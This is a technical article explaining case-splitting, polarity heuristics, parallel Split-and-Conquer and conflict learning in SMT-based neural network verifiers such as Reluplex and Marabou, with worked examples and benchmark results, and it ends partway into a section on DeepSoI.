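# Case-splitting heuristics, local search and conflict learning in SMT-based neural network verifiers

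## Neural network verification as a search over ReLU phases

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input from a given region, or finding an input on which it does not. Testing can find such an input but cannot prove that none exists. Certifiers of aircraft collision avoidance logic had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that even this many cannot rule out a fault once a neural network takes over the job, because its inputs vary continuously.

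Reluplex, the algorithm in that paper, belongs to a family of verifiers based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a branch of automated reasoning that combines a logical search over yes-or-no choices with a solver for arithmetic. Reluplex handled networks of 300 neurons, whereas earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20. Its successor Marabou, an open-source tool developed largely at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has become the usual test bed for new ideas in SMT-based verification. Given enough time, and ignoring rounding errors, a verifier of this kind settles every query. But the time can range from a second to impractically long, and much of the difference comes from the order in which the search considers cases.

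### The query and the two phases of a ReLU

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input z when z is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). So a ReLU has two phases. In the active phase its output equals its input, and in the inactive phase its output is zero. (At z = 0 the two agree.)

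A property usually has the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q", and a verifier looks for a violation. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) formulates the verification query as a set of constraints: a linear equation for each weighted sum, an equation for each ReLU, and the condition that P holds while Q fails. If some assignment of values satisfies all the constraints, the query is SAT and the assignment contains a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is UNSAT and the property holds.

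Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a running example with two ReLUs, small enough to work through by hand:

- inputs: x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1]
- ReLUs: a = ReLU(2·x1) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- output: y = −a + b
- query: can y be −0.5 or less?

The query is SAT because at (x1, x2) = (0.3, 0.7) the first ReLU outputs 0.6, the second outputs 0, and y = −0.6.

Once every ReLU has a phase, nothing non-linear is left. A choice of phase for every ReLU in the network is an activation pattern, and the example has four:

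| Phase of a | Phase of b | Inputs with this pattern | Output y | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 ≥ x2 | −x1 − x2 | yes, e.g. (0.5, 0.2) |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 | −2·x1 | yes, e.g. (0.3, 0.7) |
| inactive | active | only (0, 0) | 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x1 ≤ 0 | 0 | no |

Each row is a linear program, a problem made of linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods such as the simplex algorithm solve quickly. One could therefore verify any ReLU network by solving one linear program per pattern. But every ReLU whose phase is open doubles the number of rows, so n of them allow up to 2^n patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs.

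Many of these patterns are impossible or irrelevant, and a good verifier never examines them. But no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and there is strong reason to doubt that one exists. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by building networks that encode logical formulas. If q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes a three-way "or" with a single ReLU. The sum of n such expressions reaches n only when all n "or" conditions hold. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every instance of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula of this kind can be satisfied, which is widely believed to have no fast algorithm.

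### The triangular relaxation

The way around enumeration is to leave most phases open and reason about both at once, at the price of some precision. Suppose a verifier has worked out that the input z of a ReLU lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU is active throughout, and if u ≤ 0 it is inactive throughout; either way its phase is fixed and it costs nothing more. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unfixed. The verifier then replaces the bent line v = ReLU(z) with three linear constraints on the output v:

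- v ≥ 0
- v ≥ z
- v ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

Together they enclose a triangle whose lower two sides are the true ReLU and whose upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Wu and colleagues call this the Planet relaxation, after an earlier verifier. This convex relaxation contains every behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce. So if the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the real one. If it has a solution, the verifier has to check that solution against the actual ReLUs.

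In the example, 2·x1 ranges over [−2, 2], so the upper side of the triangle for a is a ≤ x1 + 1. The input of b ranges over [−2, 1], which gives b ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/3. A linear solver asked to find y ≤ −0.5 under these constraints might return x1 = 0, x2 = 0, a = 1, b = 0, with y = −1, which satisfies every relaxed constraint. But at that input the true values of a and y are both 0, so this is not a counterexample. It shows only that the relaxation is too loose to determine whether the network can produce y ≤ −0.5.

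Verifiers put so much effort into tightening the bounds on z because a narrower interval makes the triangle thinner, which allows fewer false behaviours. A narrower interval may also fix the phase.

### The search tree

When the relaxation fails to settle a query, the verifier makes a case split. It picks an unfixed ReLU and replaces the query with two subqueries, one for each phase. The chosen ReLU is exactly linear in each subquery, and the extra constraint often tightens bounds elsewhere. Repeated splits form a binary tree with the original query at its root. Wu and colleagues write the general procedure roughly as follows.

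1. Tighten the bounds of the current query.
2. Solve its convex relaxation.
3. If the relaxation has no solution, return UNSAT for this node.
4. If the solution also satisfies every real ReLU, return SAT.
5. Otherwise split, and run the procedure on each subquery in turn. Return SAT as soon as one of them does, and UNSAT if both do not.

Step 5 leaves two choices open. The branching heuristic chooses which ReLU to split on, and the direction heuristic chooses which of its phases to explore first. A branching heuristic can use the bounds alone, as with polarity (a score for how evenly a ReLU's input bounds lie around zero), or it can use how badly the relaxed solutions violate the ReLUs, which the sum of infeasibilities measures.

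In the same example, the verifier can split on a. In the inactive branch, a = 0, so y = b. Since b is never negative, y ≤ −0.5 is impossible and the branch closes. Any counterexample must therefore lie in the active branch, where x1 ≥ 0. The phase of b is still not fixed there, but its input bounds have shrunk from [−2, 1] to [−1, 1].

Suppose the verifier splits on b first. In the inactive branch, y = −a, and (0.3, 0.7) is still available. In the active branch, x1 ≥ x2, and since x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≥ 0 as well, which makes a active. (Swisa and Katz write that the phase of a stays open in both branches, but this is incorrect for the active one.) The output in the active branch is −x1 − x2, which equals −0.7 at (0.5, 0.2), so neither branch closes.

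Swisa and Katz present the comparison as a good split against a poor one, which is right if splits are judged by how well they close branches. But the search on a SAT query can end as soon as the verifier finds one real counterexample, so luck and the order in which it tries the two phases matter a great deal. If the verifier splits on b and tries the active phase first, it reaches a subquery with no unfixed ReLU left. The linear program is exact there, so any solution is a real counterexample and the search ends after one split. If it tries the inactive phase first, a is still unfixed, and the verifier may find another false solution and have to split again.

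An UNSAT query allows no such shortcut, because every branch has to close. On the same network, the query y ≥ 0.25 is UNSAT, since the table shows that y never exceeds 0. The relaxation at the root is too loose to prove this, because x1 = x2 = 0, a = 0, b = 2/3 satisfies all the relaxed constraints. If the verifier splits on a first, the inactive branch closes, but the active branch still admits b = 0.5 at x1 = x2 = 0 and needs a split on b. The finished tree has five nodes. If the verifier splits on b first, the active branch has y = −x1 − x2 and the inactive branch has y = −a. Both are at most 0, so both branches close and the tree has three nodes. The order in which the verifier tries the two phases does not change either count.

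*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) reports practical experience that agrees with this: the order of the cases matters little on average for UNSAT queries, but for SAT queries it can help a lot to start with a subquery that has a solution. The choice of which ReLU to split on, however, changes the size of the search tree, and in a network with hundreds of ReLUs the difference between a good and a bad choice compounds at every level.

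### How Reluplex decided when to split

Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It represents each ReLU by an input variable z and an output variable v, and temporarily allows them to violate v = max(0, z). The simplex algorithm first repairs any variable that is outside its bounds. Once all variables are within their bounds, Reluplex picks a ReLU that violates the equation and repairs it by changing either z or v. If this pushes other variables out of bounds, simplex runs again.

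On the shared example, this can succeed without a split. Suppose simplex has reached x1 = x2 = 0 with a = 0.5 and b = 0, so that y = −0.5. ReLU a is violated because its input is 0 and its output is 0.5. Raising its input to 0.5 changes x1 to 0.25. ReLU b is now violated because its input is 0.25 and its output is 0. Raising x2 to 0.25 returns b's input to 0. All the constraints now hold, so (0.25, 0.25) is a counterexample.

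The other possible repair can lead to a cycle. Lowering the output of a to 0 raises y to 0, which violates the query. Simplex can then raise a back to 0.5, and the same violation returns. Wu and colleagues (2022) identify this kind of cycling as a basic weakness of the method that only a split can break. Reluplex therefore counted the repairs to each ReLU and split on it once the count reached a threshold, in order to confine splits to the troublesome ReLUs.

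The 2017 paper gives Reluplex's splitting threshold as 5, a value found by experiment, but Wu and colleagues (2020) give it as 20. In their own runs of Marabou, they lowered the threshold from 20 to 1 for networks with ten inputs or fewer, so Marabou split almost immediately on those networks.

The test case for Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 prototype networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Later work repeatedly uses two other benchmarks, MNIST and TaxiNet. For MNIST, the verifier checks whether a slight change to a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit can make a network classify it as a specified different digit. For TaxiNet, it checks whether small changes to a camera image can shift a network's estimate of a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline by several metres.

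Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple SAT queries over two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second each and ran out of time on the rest. Its logs showed that it failed whenever it had to split, which suggests that the time goes into splitting. The comparison does not isolate the value of lazy splitting, because there were only eight queries and the SMT solvers had the added work of exact arithmetic.

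Reluplex split many times on harder properties, but far less than the worst case would allow. It proved one property for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four, using about 1.5 million splits in all. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47 out of a possible 300. Bound tightening often fixed all the remaining ReLUs after splits on about a tenth of them.

### SMT solving and clause learning

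This kind of tree search does not reuse what it finds in one branch when exploring another. If two phases fixed high in the tree cannot occur together, the verifier may have to establish this separately in thousands of branches below. SAT solvers addressed the same problem decades ago with conflict learning, which neural network verifiers have since adopted.

The Boolean satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a formula true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of literals, which are variables or their negations, and the formula is true when every clause has at least one true literal. The basic search, called DPLL after the initials of its four inventors, assigns a value to an unassigned variable and then applies unit propagation. If all but one of a clause's literals are already false, the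 remaining one must be true, so the solver sets it. The choices currently in force make up the decision trail. A conflict occurs when a clause becomes false. The solver then returns to the latest choice with an untried alternative and tries that alternative.

An SMT solver extends this to formulas about numbers. The Boolean part makes the choices, and a theory solver checks whether the choices so far are consistent with the arithmetic. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) applies this to ReLU networks. Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable, true for active and false for inactive. The theory solver uses linear programming and bound computation to test whether the chosen phases still allow a counterexample. If the bounds fix the phase of another ReLU, the solver sets its variable without having to make a decision.

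Modern solvers also use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After each conflict, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a clause, called the conflict clause, that forbids that combination. The UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25 is a small example. Let p stand for "a is active" and q for "b is active".

1. The solver decides that p is false. Then x1 ≤ 0, so b is inactive too, and y = 0. This is a conflict, and p is its only cause, so the solver learns the one-literal clause "p" and takes the decision back.
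2. Unit propagation sets p to true. The relaxation still has a solution, so the solver goes on and decides that q is true. Then y = −x1 − x2, which is at most 0. The active phase of b is enough to cause this conflict, because it forces a to be active anyway. The solver learns "not q".
3. Unit propagation sets q to false. Now y = −a, again at most 0. This conflict involves no decision that the solver could take back, so the query is UNSAT.

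With two ReLUs, the learned clauses save no work. They become useful when the trail is long and a conflict depends on only a few of its phases. Katz and colleagues describe a solver that has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth. It can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits together, since none of them contributed to the contradiction. This is backjumping, which Reluplex already did in 2017. A learned clause lets the solver jump back further. If the contradiction needs only the phases chosen at splits 2 and 5, the solver can return to split 2, where unit propagation on the new clause immediately forces the ReLU of split 5 into its other phase. The clause also rules out the same two phases if the search later reaches them by another route.

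Shorter clauses exclude more activation patterns. A clause over two phases removes a quarter of all patterns, whatever the size of the network, while a clause over forty phases removes one in 2^40. A clause that lists every choice on the trail is nearly worthless, because it forbids only the branch that the search has already finished. In the miniature run, the cause of each conflict was obvious, but in a network with hundreds of ReLUs the theory solver may establish only that the whole trail is infeasible. Finding the few phases responsible takes extra work, and clause-learning verifiers differ most in how they do this.

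CDCL solvers also restart from the root from time to time, dropping the entire decision trail but keeping the learned clauses. If the first few decisions were poor, the solver can then make better ones without repeating the conflicts that those clauses rule out.

Solvers also use conflicts to choose better decisions. The best-known rule is VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum), which Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues introduced in *Chaff*, a paper on the satisfiability solver of the same name. Every variable has a score that starts at zero. When the solver learns a clause, it adds one to the score of each variable in the clause, and all scores shrink over time. The solver branches on the unassigned variable with the highest score. The University of Freiburg's *Lecture 10* explains that the original version halved every score after every 256 conflicts, which was slow with a million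 variables. The later solver MiniSAT got the same effect by increasing the amount added to scores instead.

In the variant that *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) analyses, the scores decay after every conflict. Up to a constant factor the update is

new score = d × old score + 1 if the variable is in the learned clause, and d × old score if it is not,

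with d between 0 and 1. The smaller d is, the more the latest conflicts dominate. At one half or below, a single appearance in the newest clause outweighs any number of earlier ones, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never reaches 1 in finitely many steps. The solver then simply branches on whatever took part in the most recent conflict. The separation in the paper's title concerns the gap between search with learned clauses and plain DPLL, which can be exponential.

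It is less clear why the rule works so well. *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers* (2015) found that it overwhelmingly favours "bridge" variables, which connect otherwise separate clusters of the formula, and that it concentrates on a few clusters at a time. Those findings come from satisfiability benchmarks, and a ReLU network may not have similar clusters, because each neuron can feed every neuron in the next layer.

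Marabou lacked most of these techniques for years. Duong and colleagues argue that Reluplex lost much of the benefit of clause learning by moving case splits from the logical formula into the theory solver. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that runs a DPLL-style search with a theory solver at each node, and lists full CDCL integration as ongoing work.

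## Polarity scores and parallel splitting in Marabou, 2020

Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repeated repairs had failed, so it identified troublesome ReLUs during the search. A verifier that runs on several processors cannot use this information because it has to divide the query before the search begins. Wu and colleagues (2020) worked on this problem in Marabou, and most of their additions to the tool help produce good pieces.

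A good split produces subqueries that are easier than the original query and about equally hard. Suppose that splitting on one ReLU gives subqueries that take 10 and 300 seconds, while splitting on another gives subqueries that take 150 and 160. Both pairs need 310 seconds of computation, but two processors working in parallel finish the first pair in 300 seconds and the second in 160. Wu and colleagues observed that many splits did worse than either, with one or even both subqueries taking about as long as the original query.

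### Polarity

Nobody can know these running times in advance, so the verifier needs a cheap stand-in. For an unfixed ReLU whose input z lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, the polarity is

p = (l + u) / (u − l)

A split cuts the interval [l, u] at zero. The active phase gets u/(u − l) of the interval's length, and the inactive phase gets −l/(u − l). The polarity p is the first fraction minus the second. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is 0 when zero is exactly in the middle of the interval.

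If p is close to 1, the inactive phase restricts z to a narrow interval just below zero, which probably tightens many other bounds and makes the subquery easy. The active phase barely narrows the original interval, so its subquery stays nearly as hard as the original query. If p is near 0, each phase removes about half of the interval, and the two subqueries should be similarly hard.

Wu and colleagues argue this from the ReLU's output, but the range they give for it in the inactive phase, [l, 0], is the range of the input. The output is zero in that phase, whatever the value of l. So the argument works for the constraint that each phase puts on z, but less well for what the ReLU passes to later layers.

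A split can be balanced and still make neither subquery easier, so Marabou also considers the ReLU's position. Bound tightening runs forward through the network, so a ReLU in an early layer can affect every later layer, while one in the last hidden layer affects only the output. Marabou therefore considers only the first k% of the unfixed ReLUs in layer order and splits on the one whose polarity is closest to 0. Wu and colleagues set k to 5. In an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unfixed, that leaves 15 candidates, all in the first layer.

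In the shared example, the input of a has the bounds [−2, 2] and the input of b has [−2, 1]:

- polarity of a = (−2 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0
- polarity of b = (−2 + 1) / (1 + 2) = −1/3

Both ReLUs are in the same layer, so Marabou would split on a. For the query y ≤ −0.5, this split closes a branch immediately, so it is unbalanced in practice. For the UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25, the bounds and polarities are the same, so Marabou would again split on a, which leads to the larger of the two search trees. The property affects polarity only through the bounds it has already tightened.

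### Split-and-Conquer

Split-and-Conquer, the scheme that uses these splits, has four parameters: the initial number of pieces N0, the initial time budget T0, the number of pieces N for later divisions, and the factor F by which the budget grows.

1. Divide the original query into N0 subqueries and put each in a queue with a budget of T0.
2. Take a subquery from the queue and run the solver on it until it finishes or its budget t runs out.
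3. If the solver returns SAT, stop. The original query is SAT.
4. If the solver returns UNSAT, drop the subquery.
5. If the budget runs out, divide the subquery into N smaller ones and queue each with a budget of F × t.
6. When no subquery remains, the original query is UNSAT.

The solver calls are independent, so any number of processors can share one queue. The answer is correct if the solver is correct and the pieces together cover the whole query. When F is greater than 1, the budgets grow without limit, which in practice ensures that the procedure ends.

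Wu and colleagues set N0 to the number of processors, N to 4 and F to 1.5. They set T0, in seconds, to a tenth of the network's size. For ACAS Xu, taking its 300 ReLUs as its size, this gives the first subqueries 30 seconds, their children 45 and their grandchildren 67.5. A small T0 or F, or a large N, makes the scheme split more aggressively. With an infinite T0, it splits only once, at the start.

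Marabou uses polarity to choose the ReLU to split on only in steps 1 and 5. Step 2 still uses Reluplex, which splits on the ReLUs that reach its repair threshold, although polarity also guides the repairs. Split-and-Conquer comes from Cube-and-Conquer, a method for very hard Boolean satisfiability problems that also divides the problem first and then gives each piece to a separate solver. The Cube-and-Conquer solvers learn clauses, which Marabou could not do in 2020. *PICID* (2025), a verifier built on Marabou, later combined Split-and-Conquer with clause learning.

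A call that times out produces no answer, so its work is lost. Wu and colleagues prove that on an UNSAT query fewer than 1/N of the calls end this way. They count the nodes of a tree, but it is simpler to count what enters the queue. The first division contributes N0 subqueries and every timeout contributes N more. If t calls time out, the total number of calls is

n = N0 + N × t

and therefore t/n is less than 1/N. With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the calls are wasted. (Wu and colleagues assume that N is no larger than N0, but this count does not need the assumption.)

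The result limits the number of wasted calls, not the time they take. Suppose eight initial subqueries each have a 30-second timeout. Two time out and are split into eight new subqueries, and the other 14 calls finish in 5 seconds each. Only 2 of the 16 calls are wasted, but they take 60 of the 130 seconds. The bound also doesn't apply to SAT queries, because the search can stop while subqueries are still in the queue. If all eight initial calls time out and the ninth finds a counterexample, eight of the nine calls were wasted.

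### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

Marabou could already divide a query by cutting the range of one input in half. The simplest rule picks the input with the widest range. In the shared example, x1 has a range of width 2 and x2 of width 1, so the rule cuts x1 at 0. Since the input of a is 2·x1, this is the same as splitting on a. Cutting x2 at 0.5 would leave the input of b in [−1.5, 1] on one side and [−2, 0.5] on the other, and would fix no ReLU.

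Halving an input's range fixes a ReLU only if it moves one of the ReLU's bounds past zero, which becomes less likely as the number of inputs grows. If a first-layer ReLU weights n inputs equally and their ranges have the same width, halving one range narrows the ReLU's interval by a fraction 1/(2n). This is a tenth for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 0.06% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Halving every input's range once produces 32 subqueries for ACAS Xu and 2^784 for MNIST.

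Splitting on a ReLU always fixes at least that ReLU, however many inputs the network has. But a small network with few inputs may have hundreds of ReLUs, and one split of the input space can fix many of them at once. The better choice therefore depends on the network, and Wu and colleagues tested both methods.

### Choosing which phase to explore first

Wu and colleagues also use polarity for the direction heuristic. Marabou explores the active phase first if the chosen ReLU's polarity is positive, and the inactive phase first if it is negative. They reason that a subquery with wider bounds has more room for a counterexample.

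Marabou applies the same rule when it repairs a violated ReLU. Suppose b has input −1, with bounds [−2, 1], and output 1. Marabou can either lower the output to 0, which agrees with the inactive phase, or raise the input to 1, which agrees with the active phase. It lowers the output because the polarity, −1/3, is negative.

Width is a rough guide to where counterexamples are. If the verifier splits on b in the query y ≤ −0.5, the rule makes it try the inactive phase first. That phase covers three quarters of the input space by area, but counterexamples fill only 3/16 of the phase. They fill 7/8 of the active phase, where the search would have ended without another split. This small example shows only that the rule can pick the wrong phase first.

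### Iterative propagation

Some ReLUs never give a balanced split, because one of their phases is almost impossible. Wu and colleagues remove as many of these as they can before the search, with a step they call iterative propagation. For each unfixed ReLU, Marabou assumes the phase with the smaller interval and runs the solver for two seconds. If the solver returns UNSAT, Marabou permanently fixes the ReLU in the other phase. If time runs out, the ReLU stays unfixed. If a pass fixes any ReLUs, Marabou tries the remaining ones again, since the newly fixed phases may let it refute more. It stops after a pass that fixes none.

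On the UNSAT query y ≥ 0.25, the smaller phase of b is the active one. The solver refutes that phase, and Marabou fixes b as inactive. This leaves y = −a, which cannot reach 0.25 either, so Marabou settles the query during preparation, before the search makes any splits.

The tests are independent, so they run well in parallel, but they still take time. If every test on a 300-ReLU network used its full two seconds, one pass would take 75 seconds on eight cores. Wu and colleagues varied the time allowed per ReLU on 120 queries, using 32 cores for each. More time fixed more ReLUs and shortened the later search, but beyond eight seconds per ReLU the procedure as a whole stopped improving.

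### The experiment on 680 queries

The main experiment used three groups of networks:

- **ACAS Xu:** four safety properties on each of the 45 networks, 180 queries in all.
- **TaxiNet:** 100 robustness queries on each of two small networks, one with 2,048 inputs and 128 ReLUs, the other with 128 inputs and 176 ReLUs.
- **MNIST:** 100 robustness queries on each of three narrow, deep networks with 100, 200 and 400 ReLUs.

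Each run had a one-hour time limit. The comparison included Neurify, a verifier that computes bounds as formulas over the inputs and also runs in parallel. The table gives the number of queries solved, with SAT results before the slash and UNSAT results after it. "Hybrid" means input splitting on ACAS Xu and ReLU splitting on the image networks.

| Configuration | ACAS Xu (180) | TaxiNet (200) | MNIST (300) | All (680) |
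|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Marabou | 40 / 101 | 34 / 141 | 11 / 140 | 467 |
| Input splitting | 45 / 130 | 34 / 110 | 19 / 78 | 416 |
| ReLU splitting | 45 / 125 | 34 / 147 | 22 / 181 | 554 |
| Hybrid | 45 / 130 | 34 / 147 | 22 / 181 | 559 |
| Hybrid + direction heuristic | 45 / 131 | 34 / 147 | 26 / 183 | 566 |
| Hybrid + iterative propagation | 45 / 130 | 34 / 149 | 20 / 184 | 562 |
| Hybrid + both | 45 / 131 | 35 / 149 | 29 / 185 | 574 |
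| Neurify | 39 / 133 | 35 / 146 | 27 / 153 | 533 |

The choice between splitting on inputs and splitting on ReLUs made by far the largest difference. On MNIST, Marabou solved 203 queries with ReLU splitting, 151 with no division and 97 with input splitting. Compared with no division, input splitting reduced the number of UNSAT queries solved from 140 to 78 but raised the number of SAT queries solved from 11 to 19, probably because a search that starts in several regions at once has more chances to find a counterexample.

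On ACAS Xu, input splitting solved 175 queries and ReLU splitting solved 170. The difference comes from a single property, for which input splitting proved 42 cases and ReLU splitting 37. The two solved the same number on the other three properties. ReLU splitting therefore did only slightly worse than input splitting on the small networks, while input splitting did much worse on the large ones.

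On the MNIST networks, the advantage of ReLU splitting over the sequential solver grew with network size. ReLU splitting solved 92 queries against 82 on the smallest network, 52 against 39 on the middle one and 59 against 30 on the largest.

The other two techniques had small effects. The direction heuristic raised the total from 559 to 566, adding four SAT and three UNSAT queries. Wu and colleagues had not expected gains on UNSAT queries. They suggest that the heuristic changes how Marabou repairs ReLUs, and therefore which ReLUs reach the threshold for a split. Adding iterative propagation brought the total to 574.

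Iterative propagation also slowed down easy queries. For one ACAS Xu property, the three SAT cases took 13 seconds in total with the direction heuristic alone and 83 seconds with iterative propagation added. The combination overtook the direction heuristic alone only after about 500 seconds.

Neurify solved fewer queries than the best Marabou configuration but was much faster where it succeeded. On ACAS Xu, it proved 133 queries UNSAT in a total of 1,438 seconds, while Marabou took 53,717 seconds to prove 131. Neurify splits the input region rapidly, which works well with ACAS Xu's five inputs. But it searches that region for counterexamples by sampling points at random, and it found 39 compared with Marabou's 45. On MNIST, Neurify solved 34 fewer queries than Marabou.

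### How much of the gain comes from polarity

The sequential solver ran on one core with 8 GB of memory, while every other configuration had eight cores and 64 GB. The rise from 467 to 554 solved queries therefore reflects both ReLU splitting and eight times the hardware. Separating the two effects would require giving the sequential solver eight hours or running Split-and-Conquer on one core. The extra cores do not explain everything, because input splitting had the same number and solved 51 fewer queries than the sequential solver.

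The comparison between input splitting and ReLU splitting is fair in this respect, but it does not isolate the effect of polarity, because both the kind of split and the rule for choosing it change. A verifier that picked ReLUs at random from the first 5%, or took the first unfixed one, might have done nearly as well on MNIST, and no run in the paper rules this out.

Polarity could have been compared with existing scores such as BaBSR, which *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) proposed. BaBSR estimates how much splitting each ReLU would improve the bounds and picks the one with the highest estimate. Like polarity, it takes little computation. Later direct tests gave conflicting results. Wu and colleagues (2022) found that polarity did slightly worse than their new pseudo-impact score on image networks, while Swisa and Katz found that it did far better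 than pseudo-impact on ACAS Xu and about as well as BaBSR.

The gains from the direction heuristic and iterative propagation are easier to attribute, since the configurations differ only in those techniques. But the gains are small, and Wu and colleagues report one count per configuration with no measure of variation. On MNIST, iterative propagation alone lowered the number of SAT queries solved from 22 to 20, but adding it to the direction heuristic raised the number from 26 to 29. Wu and colleagues conclude that the two techniques complement each other. With so few queries, some of the difference could also come from runs that finished just before or just after the one-hour limit. They also tuned the parameters on a small subset of the same benchmarks, which may have slightly inflated the results of all the parallel configurations.

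Wu and colleagues assembled the hybrid row from the input-splitting and ReLU-splitting results instead of running it separately. This is harmless, since the hybrid would have done the same thing on each benchmark, but it depends on someone having picked the right kind of split for each group of networks. Marabou later automated that choice. In the version that Wu and colleagues (2024) describe, Split-and-Conquer divides inputs when there are at most ten and otherwise splits on ReLUs and similar constraints.

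In a separate test of how far Split-and-Conquer can scale, Wu and colleagues ran five of the hardest UNSAT ACAS Xu queries on Amazon's cloud with 4 to 1,000 workers. The speedup was proportional to the number of workers up to more than a hundred, and running time flattened only once a query took a few minutes. All these runs used input splitting, so it remained unclear whether ReLU splitting scales as well. That question matters more for image networks, where input splitting fails.

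### Sign activations in binarized networks

Polarity can be defined for any activation function that changes its behaviour at zero. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied it to the sign function, which returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 for all others. Binarized networks combine this function with weights of −1 or 1, so they need little memory and run fast on small devices. Earlier verifiers translated these networks into Boolean formulas, which works only if every part of the network is binary. Marabou can also handle networks that mix binary and ordinary layers.

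The polarity formula is the same for sign functions as for ReLUs. A sign function with input bounds [−10, 10] has polarity 0, and one with bounds [−10, 1] has polarity −9/11, or about −0.82. The positive phase of the second function leaves only the input interval [0, 1], so that subquery is probably much easier than the other. Marabou chooses among the first five unfixed sign functions in layer order, whereas the ReLU version considered the first 5%. The balance argument fits sign functions somewhat better than ReLUs, because both phases of a sign function fix its output to a constant, whereas an active ReLU's output still varies.

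Amir and colleagues tested the method on a binarized MNIST network with 500 robustness queries, eight cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds. Marabou solved 458 queries with polarity-based splitting and 218 without it. But the run without polarity split on the 784 inputs instead, so this experiment too compares two kinds of split and does not show how polarity would perform against another way of choosing which sign function to split on. Half of the queries also allowed each pixel to change by 1 or more, although brightness ranges only from 0 to 1. These queries almost certainly have counterexamples, so they are a poor test of robustness.

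The second test used an XNOR-Net, a partly binarized image classifier, which no one had verified before. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. It took 9 seconds on average for the 138 UNSAT queries and about 1,318 seconds for the 65 SAT queries. The bounds seem to have been enough to prove UNSAT almost immediately, while finding a counterexample took a long search. Amir and colleagues accept that this search needs more work.

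### Trial splits

Polarity is a guess about what a split would do, and a verifier can also try the split and see. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, do this in Marabou and keep a score of the polarity type only to draw up a shortlist of ten ReLUs. For each of the ten, Marabou simulates both phases, tightens the bounds, and counts how many other ReLUs become fixed. If one phase fixes m of them and the other fixes n, the score is

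m × n / (m + n + 1)

A split that fixes nine ReLUs in one phase and one in the other scores about 0.8, and a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. As in 2020, the aim is to tighten many bounds and keep the two phases balanced, but Marabou now measures both. The simulation goes two splits deep, and because it takes a lot of computation, Marabou uses it only for the top five levels of the search tree.

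Davis and colleagues say that they want to shortlist the ReLUs whose phase is most undecided, but the formula they print, the larger of u/l and l/u, favors the most lopsided ones. Both ratios are negative, so in the shared example a scores −1 and the more lopsided b scores higher, at −1/2. This is probably an error in the text.

Trial splits can also fix phases permanently, as iterative propagation does, but without having to refute a phase. If simulating both phases of one ReLU shows that another ReLU is active in each case, Marabou can fix the second ReLU as active, because one of the two phases must hold. On a set of networks from computer systems, this method cut the average time on solved queries from 148 to 115 seconds, but it made no real difference on a second set.

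Lookahead, with BaBSR making the decisions lower in the tree, raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 out of 235 on one benchmark, whose queries cover unusually broad input regions. Using lookahead on four or six levels instead of five solved only 36. On four sets of MNIST networks, with 500 queries each, the change ranged from one fewer solved query to nine more. Lookahead slowed easy queries, one of which went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, but it cut the time for a hard one from 538 seconds to 66.

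Marabou also still offers polarity-based branching in its original form. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026), a tutorial for new users, lists it and Split-and-Conquer among the options they can switch on.

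## DeepSoI: stochastic local search over activation patterns, 2022

Polarity and trial splits help a verifier choose where to split once the relaxation has failed to settle a query. Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make better use of the relaxation before each split. A linear solver that only has to satisfy the relaxed constraints may return any point that satisfies them, even if it violates the ReLUs. Their procedure, DeepSoI, has the solver minimise the sum of infeasibilities (SoI), the total amount by which an assignment violates the ReLUs. If the SoI reaches zero, the assignment is a real counterexample and the search ends without another split.

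### The sum of infeasibilities in linear programming

The idea is standard in linear programming. Each variable has a lower and an upper bound, and its infeasibility is its distance outside them. The solver minimises the sum of these distances, which is zero exactly when every variable is within its bounds.

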